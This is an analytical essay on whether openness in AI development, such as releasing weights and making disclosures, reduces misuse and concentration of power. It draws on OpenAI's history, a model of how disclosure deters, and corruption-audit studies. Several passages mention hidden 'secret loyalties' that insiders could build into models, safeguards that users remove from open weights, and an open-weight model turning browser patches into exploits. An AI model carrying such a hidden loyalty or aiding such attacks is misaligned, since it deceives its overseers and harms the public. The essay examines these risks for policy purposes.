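# Does Openness in AI Development Reduce Misuse and Concentration of Power?

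## What can be opened, to whom, and which abuses it is meant to prevent

Openness in AI development means giving outsiders information about the work, access to a system, or the system itself. Supporters have argued since at least 2015 that openness stops any small group from controlling powerful AI. Critics answer that it gives the same power to criminals and terrorists, or that it leaves the strongest companies about as free as before. The two sides often mean different things by "openness". Publishing a research paper, letting a government inspector test a model, and posting the model online for download all count, and each benefits different people.

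### How a frontier model is made, and who makes it

Frontier developers are the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers first gather and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. Then, in pre-training, they feed those examples to a neural network, a web of simple processing units, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its units. Those strengths are the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it behave as it does. Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly by rewarding outputs that people want and penalising those they do not. Building a leading system from scratch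 now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most of that money goes into producing the weights. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware to run it can use and alter the model. A developer can keep the only copy for its own use, which is called internal deployment and often comes before a public release or replaces one. It can also sell access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own machines. Such a model is closed, and the developer can monitor its use, refuse requests and close accounts. Or the developer can post the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Nobody can recall the weights after that, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and people can run the model where no one is monitoring it.

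At the beginning of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models were closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared releases on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research institute Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January. These figures probably understate the gap between insiders and everyone else, because they leave out models that companies have trained but not released.

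### The kinds of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom believed his 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, was the first academic treatment of the subject. He described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree. A laboratory can publish its algorithms but hide its plans, or do the reverse. He noted that even the most open large laboratory of the day could have been much more open, for example by putting permanent webcams and microphones in its offices.

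| What a developer opens | What outsiders gain | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Findings and algorithms they can reuse | Good in the near term; later it may tighten the race between developers |
| Data | The material a model learned from | No separate verdict |
| Safety techniques | Methods of control, knowledge of risks | "Unambiguously good", if little else leaks with them |
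| Capabilities and forecasts | What AI can do now and what its makers expect next | Mixed: better oversight and preparation, possibly a faster race |
| Goals, plans and governance | What the developer wants and who decides | Generally welcome |
| Weights | The working model itself | Not on his list |

Releasing weights should be considered separately from releasing code. Bostrom reasoned that if every laboratory had the same code, they would still differ in computing power and data. A developer that releases weights gives away what its computing power and data produced. The recipient still needs hardware, but much less of it. In an overview of the debate, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University pointed out that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new material, takes far less computing power than the original training.

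A model can have open weights without being open in other ways. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for in its influential definition of open-source AI. People with the weights can test the model on any input without knowing what data it was trained on.

Transparency, the part of openness that concerns information, lets outsiders learn what a developer has built, knows, plans and does. A disclosure is a single release of such information to the public or a regulator, whether voluntary or required by law. Developers disclose a good deal through system cards, the reports they publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies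 published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, separated strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, from technical information, such as papers, data and code. She pointed out that a developer could share even the code in part, publishing the objective function, which sets the target, and withholding the part that does the optimising. The public could then check whether the target matches society's values without receiving a working system. Krakovna also noted that any such scheme is weakened because outsiders can hardly verify how much of its technical information a company has shared.

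### Who gets to see

The audience can matter as much as the content. Anything a developer tells the public also reaches its rivals and people with bad intentions. The developer can tell a regulator more in confidence, but then citizens have to trust the regulator. Independent researchers need deeper access than the public. Bostrom's argument for granting it was that a team can fool itself about its system's safety more easily than about the system's abilities, because it gets more objective feedback on abilities. Outsiders might therefore improve safety work more than they speed up other work.

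Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities would show a government when and where to step in and nationalise a leading project, while openness about science and code would spread development more widely and leave the government less to take over. He also describes a disagreement over who should be informed. Technocrats, with Europe's disputes over genetically modified organisms in mind, may prefer to inform only selected experts. Supporters of direct democracy would reply that the stakes are too high to leave decisions to programmers, chief executives and officials.

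### Four harms

Outsider misuse is harmful use of AI by people who do not control its development, such as a criminal who has a model write malware or a terrorist who asks it about pathogens. Insider misuse is harmful use by those who do control it, such as company leaders or officials. The difference matters for policy because restricting a model's release does not stop insiders, who already have it. Insiders could also tamper with the model, for example by building in a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve others. Outsiders would struggle to notice such misuse or tampering, because the public knows least about the systems that companies use only in-house.

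Power is concentrated when a few people or organisations can decide important matters without others being able to check them, even if no one has yet abused that power. According to OpenAI (2024), Elon Musk asked in late 2017 for majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive in a planned for-profit version of the laboratory. The other founders refused because they objected to any individual having absolute control over it.

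Capture occurs when a regulator or rule is bent to serve those it ought to restrain. Each camp accuses the other of it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, quoted by CSET, charged that lobbyists for large companies were talking up the dangers of AI to win licensing rules that would burden their open-source competitors. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes "open-washing", in which companies call their systems open to influence regulators and customers while withholding the parts needed for real scrutiny.

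Information does little against these last harms unless somebody imposes a sanction for what it reveals. The sanction can be a fine, a lawsuit, lost customers, lost staff or an election defeat for the developer's allies.

Releasing a model's weights can reduce concentration of power while making misuse easier. The Chinese company Z.ai has released the weights of GLM-5.3, so anyone with the hardware can run it without asking OpenAI or Anthropic for access. This works against concentration in a market where Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, counted only four substantive providers of closed models. But attackers can download the model too. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put its hacking ability six to seven months behind the best closed models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October 2026 it turned security fixes for the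 Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so the attacks relied on both public fixes and public weights.

An equally capable closed model could presumably have done the same work. Researchers therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. In this case, part of the added risk is that no company can notice the pattern of misuse and close the attacker's account.

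### From open to closed

On 11 December 2015, a group with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory. Its announcement said that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). The laboratory would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against the misuse of AI was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small set of people could hold such power alone. According to an extract on the website Afflictor, he also said in that interview that he favoured having many AIs over a small number.

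Levy asked whether Dr. Evil could use the technology too. Musk called that an excellent question and said the founders had debated it. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reprinted the exchange within the week. Musk spoke of misuse, but the reason he gave concerns concentration of power. His argument covers ordinary criminals only if others can counter them. Greg Brockman, another founder, made that case in March 2016, arguing that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. That holds only where defence can keep up with attack. Bostrom imagined a microbe that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to guard against. In that case, every additional holder of the technology makes a disaster more likely, however evenly the technology is spread.

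The founders had privately attached conditions to openness from the start. Three weeks before the launch, Altman proposed bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk, in an email OpenAI later published, that the laboratory should become "less open" as it got closer to its goal. He read the name OpenAI as a promise to share the benefits of AI with everyone once it existed, and saw no duty to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever thought sharing everything was still right for the time being because it helped recruitment. Bostrom described the same motive, writing that talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish because publications build their reputations.

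OpenAI then became less open in stages. In 2018 it removed a line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" from its statement to the tax authorities, as the programmer Simon Willison found. Fear of giving criminals a working system does not easily explain that deletion, because plans and capabilities are strategic information. In the Charter it adopted the same year, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, while sharing safety research would become more important. In an interview with Cncentrate, Levy said the laboratory's wariness about simply releasing its models began with GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

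The need for money probably also made OpenAI less open. By early 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than a non-profit could raise, and investors have little reason to pay for what competitors can copy. Musk later sued, and his complaint called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI responded by publishing the email in which Musk had answered "Yup" to the idea of becoming less open. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing, as the company ceded almost three-quarters of the non-profit's control to private investors and employees.

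Other leading laboratories have also closed their best work. In 2017 Bostrom wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest results, sometimes with the code. On 1 September 2026 the four highest-ranked models in Mozilla's survey were all closed, and the next four were open. But Mozilla also reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights that summer, and that the US government debated a ban and decided against it.

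Bostrom had considered this path in advance. A project could stay open while the technology was weak and close once it became dangerous. This would avoid many of the drawbacks of openness, but it would also give up a main benefit, because a policy that the project can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". Releasing a model's weights is a more credible commitment because no one can take them back, but it commits the developer only for that model, not its successors.

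### The positions today

People who most fear concentration of power tend to favour open release. CSET collected three views on the question. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that proprietary systems controlling people's access to information are a much greater danger in the short term than any imagined catastrophe from open ones. The Centre for the Governance of AI accepts that open-sourcing has brought substantial net benefits for most software, but argues that for some highly capable models the risks may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. The writer David Evan Harris also wants no single entity to act as gatekeeper, but considers unsecured AI an enormous risk that nobody can yet contain.

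Krakovna thought complete secrecy and complete openness both looked really bad and wanted separate rules for different kinds of information. Smith and colleagues warn that even under a careful compromise, a dominant company can open selected parts of its work, let outsiders improve them for free and set the standards that everyone else builds on, without giving up meaningful control.

The disagreement is therefore about which acts of openness, towards which audiences, keep those who control AI from abusing it or escaping every check, and how much misuse by outsiders each act enables.

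## How disclosure is supposed to restrain a powerful organisation

A sanction is only one link in the chain by which disclosure can restrain a developer. Suppose the leaders of an AI company want to use an unreleased model to dig up private material on the legislators who oversee them. Disclosure holds them back only if six things happen:

1. Someone produces a record of what the model did, such as a usage log or a report to a regulator.
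2. The record is true and leaves out nothing important.
3. It reaches a person outside the group that did the digging.
4. That person understands it well enough to recognise the abuse.
5. That person imposes a sanction, or alerts someone who will.
6. The leaders expect all this in advance and drop the idea.

The restraint comes from the sixth step. A sanction that surprises the leaders comes too late to help the legislators, though it may deter the next company. The earlier steps matter because leaders who doubt any of them have less reason to hold back.

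### Bentham and Brandeis

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham worked out much of this for governments two centuries ago. In *On Publicity*, he called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and said it should not be the system of a regular government. His *Securities against Misrule*, dated to 1822 in Amante's *The liberty of the press and opinion in Jeremy Bentham's philosophy* (2013), explains how publicity could limit a ruler. The public learns of the government's acts, forms opinions of them and makes those opinions known, and so judges its rulers as what Bentham called the Public-Opinion Tribunal. He admitted that this tribunal was partly a fiction and could not give orders. It had only influence, like that of young children over parents who hold absolute power over them.

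Bentham wanted opinions made public as well as acts, presumably because a ruler has little to fear from people who each disapprove in private. He also anticipated the objection that asking rulers to pass laws against their own abuses seems as absurd as seeking protection from an armed man by giving him more weapons. He replied that rulers may not mind a check on abuses by subordinates and the rich, which bring rulers no benefit, and may not foresee how publicity could limit their own abuses. The second reason is weak when a company decides what to publish about itself, since its leaders can usually tell which disclosures would hurt them.

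Publicity can also help those who behave well. In *Vigilance and Confidence*, Bruno interprets Bentham as saying that citizens stay suspicious of authorities in general, while publicity lets particular officials earn their trust. A developer with nothing to hide therefore has its own reason to want disclosure.

The American lawyer Louis Brandeis applied the idea to private power in *Other People's Money* (1913), an attack on the small group of bankers who controlled much of American finance. He wrote that "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants." J. P. Morgan & Co. had received $12.5 million for managing the syndicate that promoted the Steel Trust, plus a share of another $50 million. Brandeis wanted the law to let bankers set their own fees but make them state those fees in every advertisement for a security, so that investors could refuse to buy.

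Brandeis had weak evidence that investors would refuse. In London that spring, bankers had offered nine issues worth about $136 million, and the public had bought only about a tenth. But the newspaper he quoted said the public was holding back in the hope of buying the same securities more cheaply later, and Brandeis did not trace the refusal to any new disclosure. The episode does show that investors could impose a cost because they could keep their money and wait.

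Brandeis was more convincing on how disclosure fails. A British law had required a similar statement of facts, but promoters only had to file it with a public official, and investors could waive the requirement. He blamed both provisions for the law's failure and wanted the facts printed in "good, large type" in every notice to investors, with no waiver. He also wanted the notice to name everyone who shared in the fees. A banker had told him or an acquaintance about giving $10,000 of stock to the president of a leading local bank, who might otherwise have shrugged when customers asked about the investment. People who cannot judge a disclosure themselves rely on experts, whom a company can pay.

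### The action cycle

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who directed a project on transparency policy at Harvard, turned these ideas into a general model. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) calls it the action cycle. A law makes an organisation release information, users act differently because of it, and the organisation notices and responds. *Governance by Transparency*, the opening chapter of their later book, gives the example of American car safety ratings. The government rated each model's risk of rolling over from one to five stars. Buyers were supposed to choose safer cars, and makers of the most top-heavy models were supposed to redesign them as sales fell.

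*Full Disclosure* (2007) distinguishes a policy that has effects from one that is effective. If shoppers ignore the nutrition label on a packet of cookies, the label has no effect. If they switch to cookies with less sugar and more saturated fat, the label has an effect but does not reduce heart disease. It is effective only if people end up eating better. An AI disclosure rule could also have effects without being effective. If customers chose models by a published safety score, developers might improve the score without reducing the dangers it leaves untested.

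Information also has to suit the people meant to use it. According to Fung and colleagues, users must find it valuable, come across it when making a decision, and understand it. Labels on hazardous chemicals in American workplaces had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little say over conditions. Rules on disclosing medical errors failed because it took long investigation to tell an error from an unavoidable bad outcome, patients mostly chose hospitals on the advice of doctors and family, and mistakes usually happened with few people present. Having so few witnesses would also make it hard to police a company's private use of its own model.

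The organisation also has to understand what people want from it. A safety standard specifies what it must do, and a tax sets a price on each unit of pollution. With disclosure, it has to infer what people want from lost sales, protests or a falling share price, and both sides remain "free to take no action at all", as *Full Disclosure* puts it. A chemical company may see bad publicity about its emissions without realising that its neighbours mainly fear carcinogens. Even a company that understands may be slow to change. A carmaker, for example, needs three or four years to design a new model.

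Some organisations act before anyone has reacted. Fung and colleagues report that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the government first published their emissions. These promises are good evidence for the last step of the chain, because the companies were responding to consequences they only expected. They are weaker evidence that the air became cleaner. Overall releases fell, but some companies may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals, and others only changed how they estimated their emissions.

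### A condition for deterrence

The chain leads to a simple rule. Let *G* be what the decision-makers gain from an abuse, *S* the sanction they would suffer, and *p* the probability that every link up to the sanction holds. Disclosure deters the abuse when

*G* < *p* × *S*.

The probability *p* is the product of the probabilities of the first five links, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have held. Because the sixth link is the decision-makers' own comparison, the probabilities that matter are the ones they believe. The figures below are invented.

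| Link | Probability | Chance that the chain has held so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone produces a record | 0.7 | 70% |
| The record is true and complete | 0.8 | 56% |
| It reaches an outsider | 0.9 | 50% |
| The outsider understands it | 0.7 | 35% |
| Someone imposes the sanction | 0.5 | 18% |

Each link has at least a 50% chance of holding, but the chance that all of them hold is less than one in five. To deter an abuse worth $100 million to the company, the sanction therefore has to exceed about $570 million.

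The example also shows where reform would help most. A rule ensuring that every true record reaches an outsider would raise that probability from 0.9 to 1, but lower the necessary sanction only to about $510 million. Raising the chance of a sanction from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower it to about $315 million. If the abuse involves a model that the company uses only in-house, and the chance of any record is 0.1, the necessary sanction rises to almost $4 billion, and better publication of the records that do exist would achieve very little.

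Real decisions are more complicated. The links may depend on one another, as when a determined newspaper both uncovers a record and explains it to readers. Leaders may be reckless, or may fear prison more than any sum of money can represent. The gain may also go to an executive while shareholders pay the fine, in which case *G* and *S* have to be measured for the executive.

*S* should include only the extra penalty for behaving badly. If the public punishes a company as harshly for reporting a flaw as for concealing one, its safest course is not to look for flaws, and a disclosure rule can then leave everyone knowing less.

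### Why a fine is not enough

California's law on frontier developers allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune (November 2026). That is about $1 million every eight minutes.

Revenue overstates what a company gains from an abuse, since most of the money would come in anyway and much of it goes on costs. Suppose a developer conceals a bad test result to avoid postponing a launch, and the delay would have cost it only 5% of one week's revenue, or about $65 million. Even if it were certain to pay a $1 million fine, it would come out $64 million ahead. With the table's 18% chance of a fine, the expected fine is about $180,000. If the concealment counted as a hundred separate violations, that would rise to about $18 million, still far less than the $65 million saved.

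At those odds the sanction would have to exceed about $370 million. If customers who bring in 1% of revenue left for a year, the company would lose about $680 million. If a court or licensing authority stopped all its sales for a week, it would lose up to $1.3 billion. The cost of losing senior researchers is harder to estimate, but could be higher than either if it let a rival pull ahead. Any serious deterrent for a company this rich therefore has to come mainly from its reputation, its staff, the courts or a licence that the state can withhold.

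Customers are the least reliable of these checks on abuses of power. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects his own health, but a business that drops an AI model because its developer spied on legislators benefits the public at large and may end up with a worse tool. It also has few alternatives if it wants a leading closed model. Customers have much more reason to leave over something that threatens them directly, such as a developer reading their confidential files.

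Staff see more than customers do, and sooner. But many own shares in the company, and staff who damage its reputation also reduce the value of their shares. Courts can order a company to stop and can set damages according to the harm, but a case needs someone with the right to sue and may take years.

Unlike the other sanctions, a licence can stop a developer from selling a model until it shows its test results. This greatly strengthens what is often the weakest step in disclosure, getting the developer to produce a record. Licensing also gives officials power over who may build AI, and gives established companies a reason to try to capture the regulator. It does nothing about models that a company never sells, unless the licence also covers training or internal use.

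### Correcting honest mistakes

Disclosure can also correct errors, and this may not require a sanction, because a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe would usually want to know. But the information has to reach someone competent to find the mistake, and the developer has to listen to them.

Bostrom gave the best-known argument that outsiders are especially useful for safety. He began by noting that when a company keeps its system secret, outside experts cannot help make it safer or more capable, so opening the system might speed up both kinds of work. Anyone who favours openness therefore has to explain why outsiders would help more with safety.

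Bostrom argued that a team can deceive itself more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because a system that lacks an ability soon fails at a task, while an unsafe one may show nothing wrong for a long time. He compared this to a dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which flu researchers disagreed with epidemiologists, who work in a neighbouring field.

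He offered the argument as speculation, and some of its premises are stronger than others. The claim about feedback seems right for dangers that are rare or hidden, such as a secret loyalty that shows itself only in certain circumstances. It is less true of frequent failures, because if users can easily trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, the developer will hear of it soon after release. Feedback about ability is also incomplete. A test can prove that a model can do something, but a failed test may only mean that the testers did not know how to get the best out of the model. A developer can therefore underestimate a dangerous ability, and outsiders might correct that error too.

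The premise that outsiders are less biased needs more support. They have not staked years of work on the system, which should help, but they can have interests of their own. Fung and colleagues point out that local environmental groups may exaggerate a toxic threat to attract members, and an AI safety group could do the same. Outsiders who depend on a developer for access or money may instead understate the risks. The flu dispute shows that insiders and their neighbours can disagree, but not that the neighbours were right.

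Bostrom had a second reason to expect more safety work from outsiders. Everyone benefits from safety, so a company has too little incentive to pay for it, while independent researchers and their funders may be more public-spirited. But he also thought careless outsiders might dilute the work of an unusually conscientious laboratory. They may prefer to improve the system's abilities because that is more fun or shows off their skill. He warned that most groups will think themselves unusually conscientious whether they are or not, so any of them could cite this risk as an excuse for secrecy.

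The argument best supports giving independent researchers detailed access to look for rare and hidden dangers, while sharing as little as possible that would help rivals. Such access does much less to prevent deliberate abuse, because it helps by alerting leaders to mistakes, and leaders who use a model to spy on legislators are doing so intentionally.

### Informing later laws

Information can also restrain developers by prompting legislators to write new laws, which bind even companies that ignored every earlier scandal. A congressional inquiry, the Pujo Committee, had just published the facts about the bankers' power, and Brandeis praised this as a necessary first step towards reform. His own proposal, that bankers print their commissions, was meant instead to put pressure on every later sale of securities.

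*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in September 2024, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It argued that more transparency would help future policymakers as well as consumers and the public. It proposed a system for reporting harms that appear after a model's release. Some of these reports would point to dangers that existing agencies could already deal with, and others would reveal gaps that need a new law. Such disclosure can therefore be useful even if customers don't read it and companies don't change their conduct that year.

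Disclosure can take a long time to lead to legislation. Congress passed the Food and Drug Act of 1906 after journalists had described filthy meatpacking plants. Congress did not require companies selling stock to reveal their earnings and liabilities until 1933, twenty years after Brandeis's article and after millions of Americans had lost their savings in the crash of 1929. A late law is still useful when a society can survive and repair the harm. But Bommasani and colleagues warn that some harms from powerful AI could be irreversible, and the law has to be in place before those harms occur.

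## Evidence from government corruption

Several governments have tested parts of this chain on their own officials, sometimes choosing at random whom to expose. Random selection lets researchers compare exposed officials with others who differ from them only by chance. There are too few frontier AI developers for such an experiment, so studies of mayors and village heads are some of the best evidence on whether exposure restrains people in power.

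### When voters punish corrupt mayors

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about ten days to check how it had spent federal money. The central audit office then sent the findings to prosecutors and the local legislature, and gave the media a summary. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied the 373 audited municipalities whose mayors could run for re-election in October 2004. The audit reports came out before the election in 205 of them and afterwards in the other 168.

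On average, a report released before the election lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be random. But early reports helped clean mayors and hurt the more corrupt ones. Ferraz and Finan counted the violations in each report, such as rigged tenders, diverted funds and inflated invoices. When the report came out too late for voters to see it, about 40% of mayors were re-elected, almost regardless of how corrupt they were. When it came out in time, about 53% of mayors with a clean report were re-elected, but only about 20% of those with three violations. Voters seem to have assumed some corruption and punished only the mayors who were more corrupt than they expected.

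In the researchers' preferred estimate, which excludes eleven municipalities with more than five violations, a mayor lost seven points for each additional violation. Including those municipalities reduces the loss to about four points, which is no longer statistically significant, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Local radio made a large difference. Only 27% of the municipalities had their own AM station. In a town with one station, a report of three violations cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points, compared with less than 4 in a town without one. A clean report in a town with a station raised the mayor's chance by 17 points. Stations were not assigned by lottery, so towns that have them may differ in other ways, but the result held when Ferraz and Finan accounted for differences in income, literacy and political competition. Rival candidates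 also publicized the audits. In the small city of Vicosa, the challenger showed the audit report on a large screen downtown and beat the mayor by 200 votes.

The study tests whether publishing audit findings leads to sanctions. Auditors had produced a record in every municipality, but voters could act on it only in some. The comparison cannot show whether mayors who expected an audit stole less.

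### Why other campaigns failed to move voters

A single striking study can mislead, especially if journals rarely publish studies that find no effect. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues therefore coordinated seven randomised trials in six countries and committed to a method of pooling the results before they saw the data. The trials, known as Metaketa I and reported in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (2019), gave voters information about their politicians' performance before an election. Overall, the pooled results showed no evidence that typical nonpartisan information campaigns change how people vote.

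EGAP's *Metaketa I*, a summary by the research network behind the trials, reports separate estimates for the effects of good and bad news. Both were close to zero so, unlike in Brazil, the two did not simply cancel out.

The contrast with Brazil suggests some explanations. Brazilian voters heard about frauds that official auditors had documented, often from a radio host they knew or a challenger who wanted the mayor's job. A nonpartisan leaflet has nobody like that to promote it, and it reaches people one at a time, so a voter who is angered by it can't tell whether anyone else is.

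The timing of disclosure may also matter. EGAP's *Strengthening Local Political Accountability Through Information in Uganda* recommends releasing information about politicians' performance long before an election, so that politicians have time to improve and challengers have time to decide to run. It also warns that disclosure does little in safe seats, though a winning margin of about 22 points was close enough for it to work. A campaign in the last weeks before a vote gives people new facts about the same candidates, but party loyalty or the lack of a better option may matter more to them.

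These explanations are plausible, but the pooled trials were not designed to test which is correct, and Dunning and colleagues' analysis of when campaigns might work better was exploratory. The Brazilian study is probably the better guide to how a documented scandal can affect a competitive election, and Metaketa I is probably the better guide to the effect of an ordinary release of information.

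*Transparency Is Not Enough* (Lindstedt and Naurin, 2010) compared countries and reached a similar conclusion. Transparency went with lower corruption mainly where education and a widely read press allowed the public to use the information (publicity), and where free elections allowed the public to remove officials (accountability). Information released by officials had a weaker link to lower corruption than information brought out by others, such as a free press. Countries with good schools and fair elections differ from others in many ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than a lottery, but it agrees with the results from Brazilian radio.

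### Whether officials steal less

Voting out a corrupt mayor removes one person. Exposure would achieve far more if other officials stole less because they feared it.

By February 2015, Brazil's audit lottery had reached 1,949 municipalities, some more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared municipalities having their first audit with ones that had been audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the second group. In municipalities with local media, it also fell by 7.5% for each additional neighbour audited, which suggests that mayors learned from each other's exposure. The audits saved about R$567,000 a year per municipality, or just under 4% of average federal transfers. The researchers estimate that 30% of the audited money had been diverted.

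Most of the improvement seems to have come from the courts. A past audit made legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. Using a model of how mayors weigh risks, Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to higher expected legal penalties. This share depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 8% figure comes directly from the lottery. In the same model, raising expected legal penalties by a tenth would cut corruption by almost a tenth. Telling every mayor about audits in neighboring municipalities would do much less, because some mayors would learn that audits were rarer than they had feared.

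Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig in which the audit office told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Puerto Rico, Bobonis and colleagues found that audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but that the effect had faded by later rounds. Politicians there, unlike Brazilian mayors, could anticipate the audits.

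Even in Brazil, the effect did not extend to all officials. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied bureaucrats rather than politicians after the same audits. In the short run, they found improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. They call this surprising because Brazilian law allows severe penalties for corrupt bureaucrats. Evidently, having such penalties in law is not enough to deter corruption.

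The clearest test of deterrence comes from Indonesia. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road, at an average project cost of about $8,900. Before construction began, some villages learned that the state audit agency would certainly inspect the project and read its findings aloud at a village meeting. The others faced the usual audit chance of about 4%.

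Olken measured missing money as the gap between what each village reported spending on its road and an independent estimate of the road's cost. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Missing money averaged 27.7% of spending in villages facing the usual audit risk and 19.2% in those expecting an audit. The engineers finished measuring before the final audits took place, and villages that had already had an early inspection did no better than those still waiting for one. The threat of an audit was therefore enough to change behaviour, which is the last link of the chain.

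However, missing money fell by only about 30%, even though the chance of an inspection rose 25-fold. Auditors found faults in 90% of the villages, mostly in paperwork, such as missing receipts or tenders that broke the rules. These faults were associated with more missing money, but they rarely proved theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, and so had more to lose, missing money fell to about 6%.

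Some officials may also have profited by giving work to relatives. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and the auditors did not check who was hired. Olken considers whether relatives were more reliable workers, but thinks the evidence leans towards favouritism.

### What citizens do with information

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. The committee building each road had to account for its spending at three public meetings, which members of the village elite usually dominated. In some villages, Olken's team sent hundreds of invitations. In others, it also attached an anonymous comment form and had the results read out at the meeting. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%. The table shows the change in missing money, in percentage points.

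| | Certain audit | Invitations | Invitations and comment forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road costs | −8.5 | −2.1 | −2.2 |
| Materials | −7.8 | +1.4 | −2.8 |
| Unskilled wages | −7.7 | −18.7 | −9.9 |

Only the effects of audits on total costs and of invitations on wages are statistically significant, and only at a lenient threshold. The pattern is still plausible, because a worker who comes to a meeting can recover his own unpaid wages, while a villager who complains about missing gravel takes all the risk and shares the better road with everyone. Materials made up about two-thirds of road costs, so protecting wages did little to reduce the total amount missing. The comment forms did reduce missing money when schools handed them out, which kept village leaders from steering the forms to their supporters.

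In *Monitoring Corruption* (2020), Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalyzed Olken's experiment and found that public participation had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. Villagers may have left the monitoring to the auditors. If so, Olken's averages understate what citizens can do alone, and adding public participation to a strong audit may achieve less than their separate effects suggest.

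The best-known success of publicity without auditors comes from Uganda. In the mid-1990s, most of the money the central government sent to primary schools for supplies disappeared in district offices. The government then began using newspapers to publish its monthly transfers to each district. *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2005) reports that the average school received 24% of its grant in 1995 and 82% in 2001. To separate the effect of the newspapers from other changes, Reinikka and Svensson compared schools at different distances from the nearest newspaper outlet. Head teachers closer to an outlet knew more about the grant, and their schools received more of it.

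The economist Paul Collier later wrote that scrutiny had raised the share of the grant reaching schools from about 20% to 90%. Hubbard (2007) objected in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context* that much else had changed in those years. Districts had received the school grant in a lump sum with other grants and did not have to account for it separately. The government switched to conditional grants, which it later paid into separate bank accounts. In 1997 it made primary education free for up to four children per family, so parents across the country knew that the state was supposed to pay. Foreign donors also made their aid depend on the money reaching schools.

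Hubbard reports that schools with access to newspapers improved by about 14 points more than schools without, which is about a quarter of the total rise of 58 points. The comparison may understate the effect of publicity, because radio and public notice boards also carried information about school funding. But it gives little support to the claim that newspapers caused most of the improvement. Reinikka and Svensson once suggested that the information campaign explained nearly 75% of the fall in diversion. They left that figure out of later versions of their paper, and Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with its assumptions.

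Hubbard's other objection, that the amount diverted fell by only 12% after adjusting for inflation, is weaker. The grant had grown to about four times its earlier value, so officials had far more money to steal and still took less. Hubbard himself thought that losses would probably have risen without the new safeguards.

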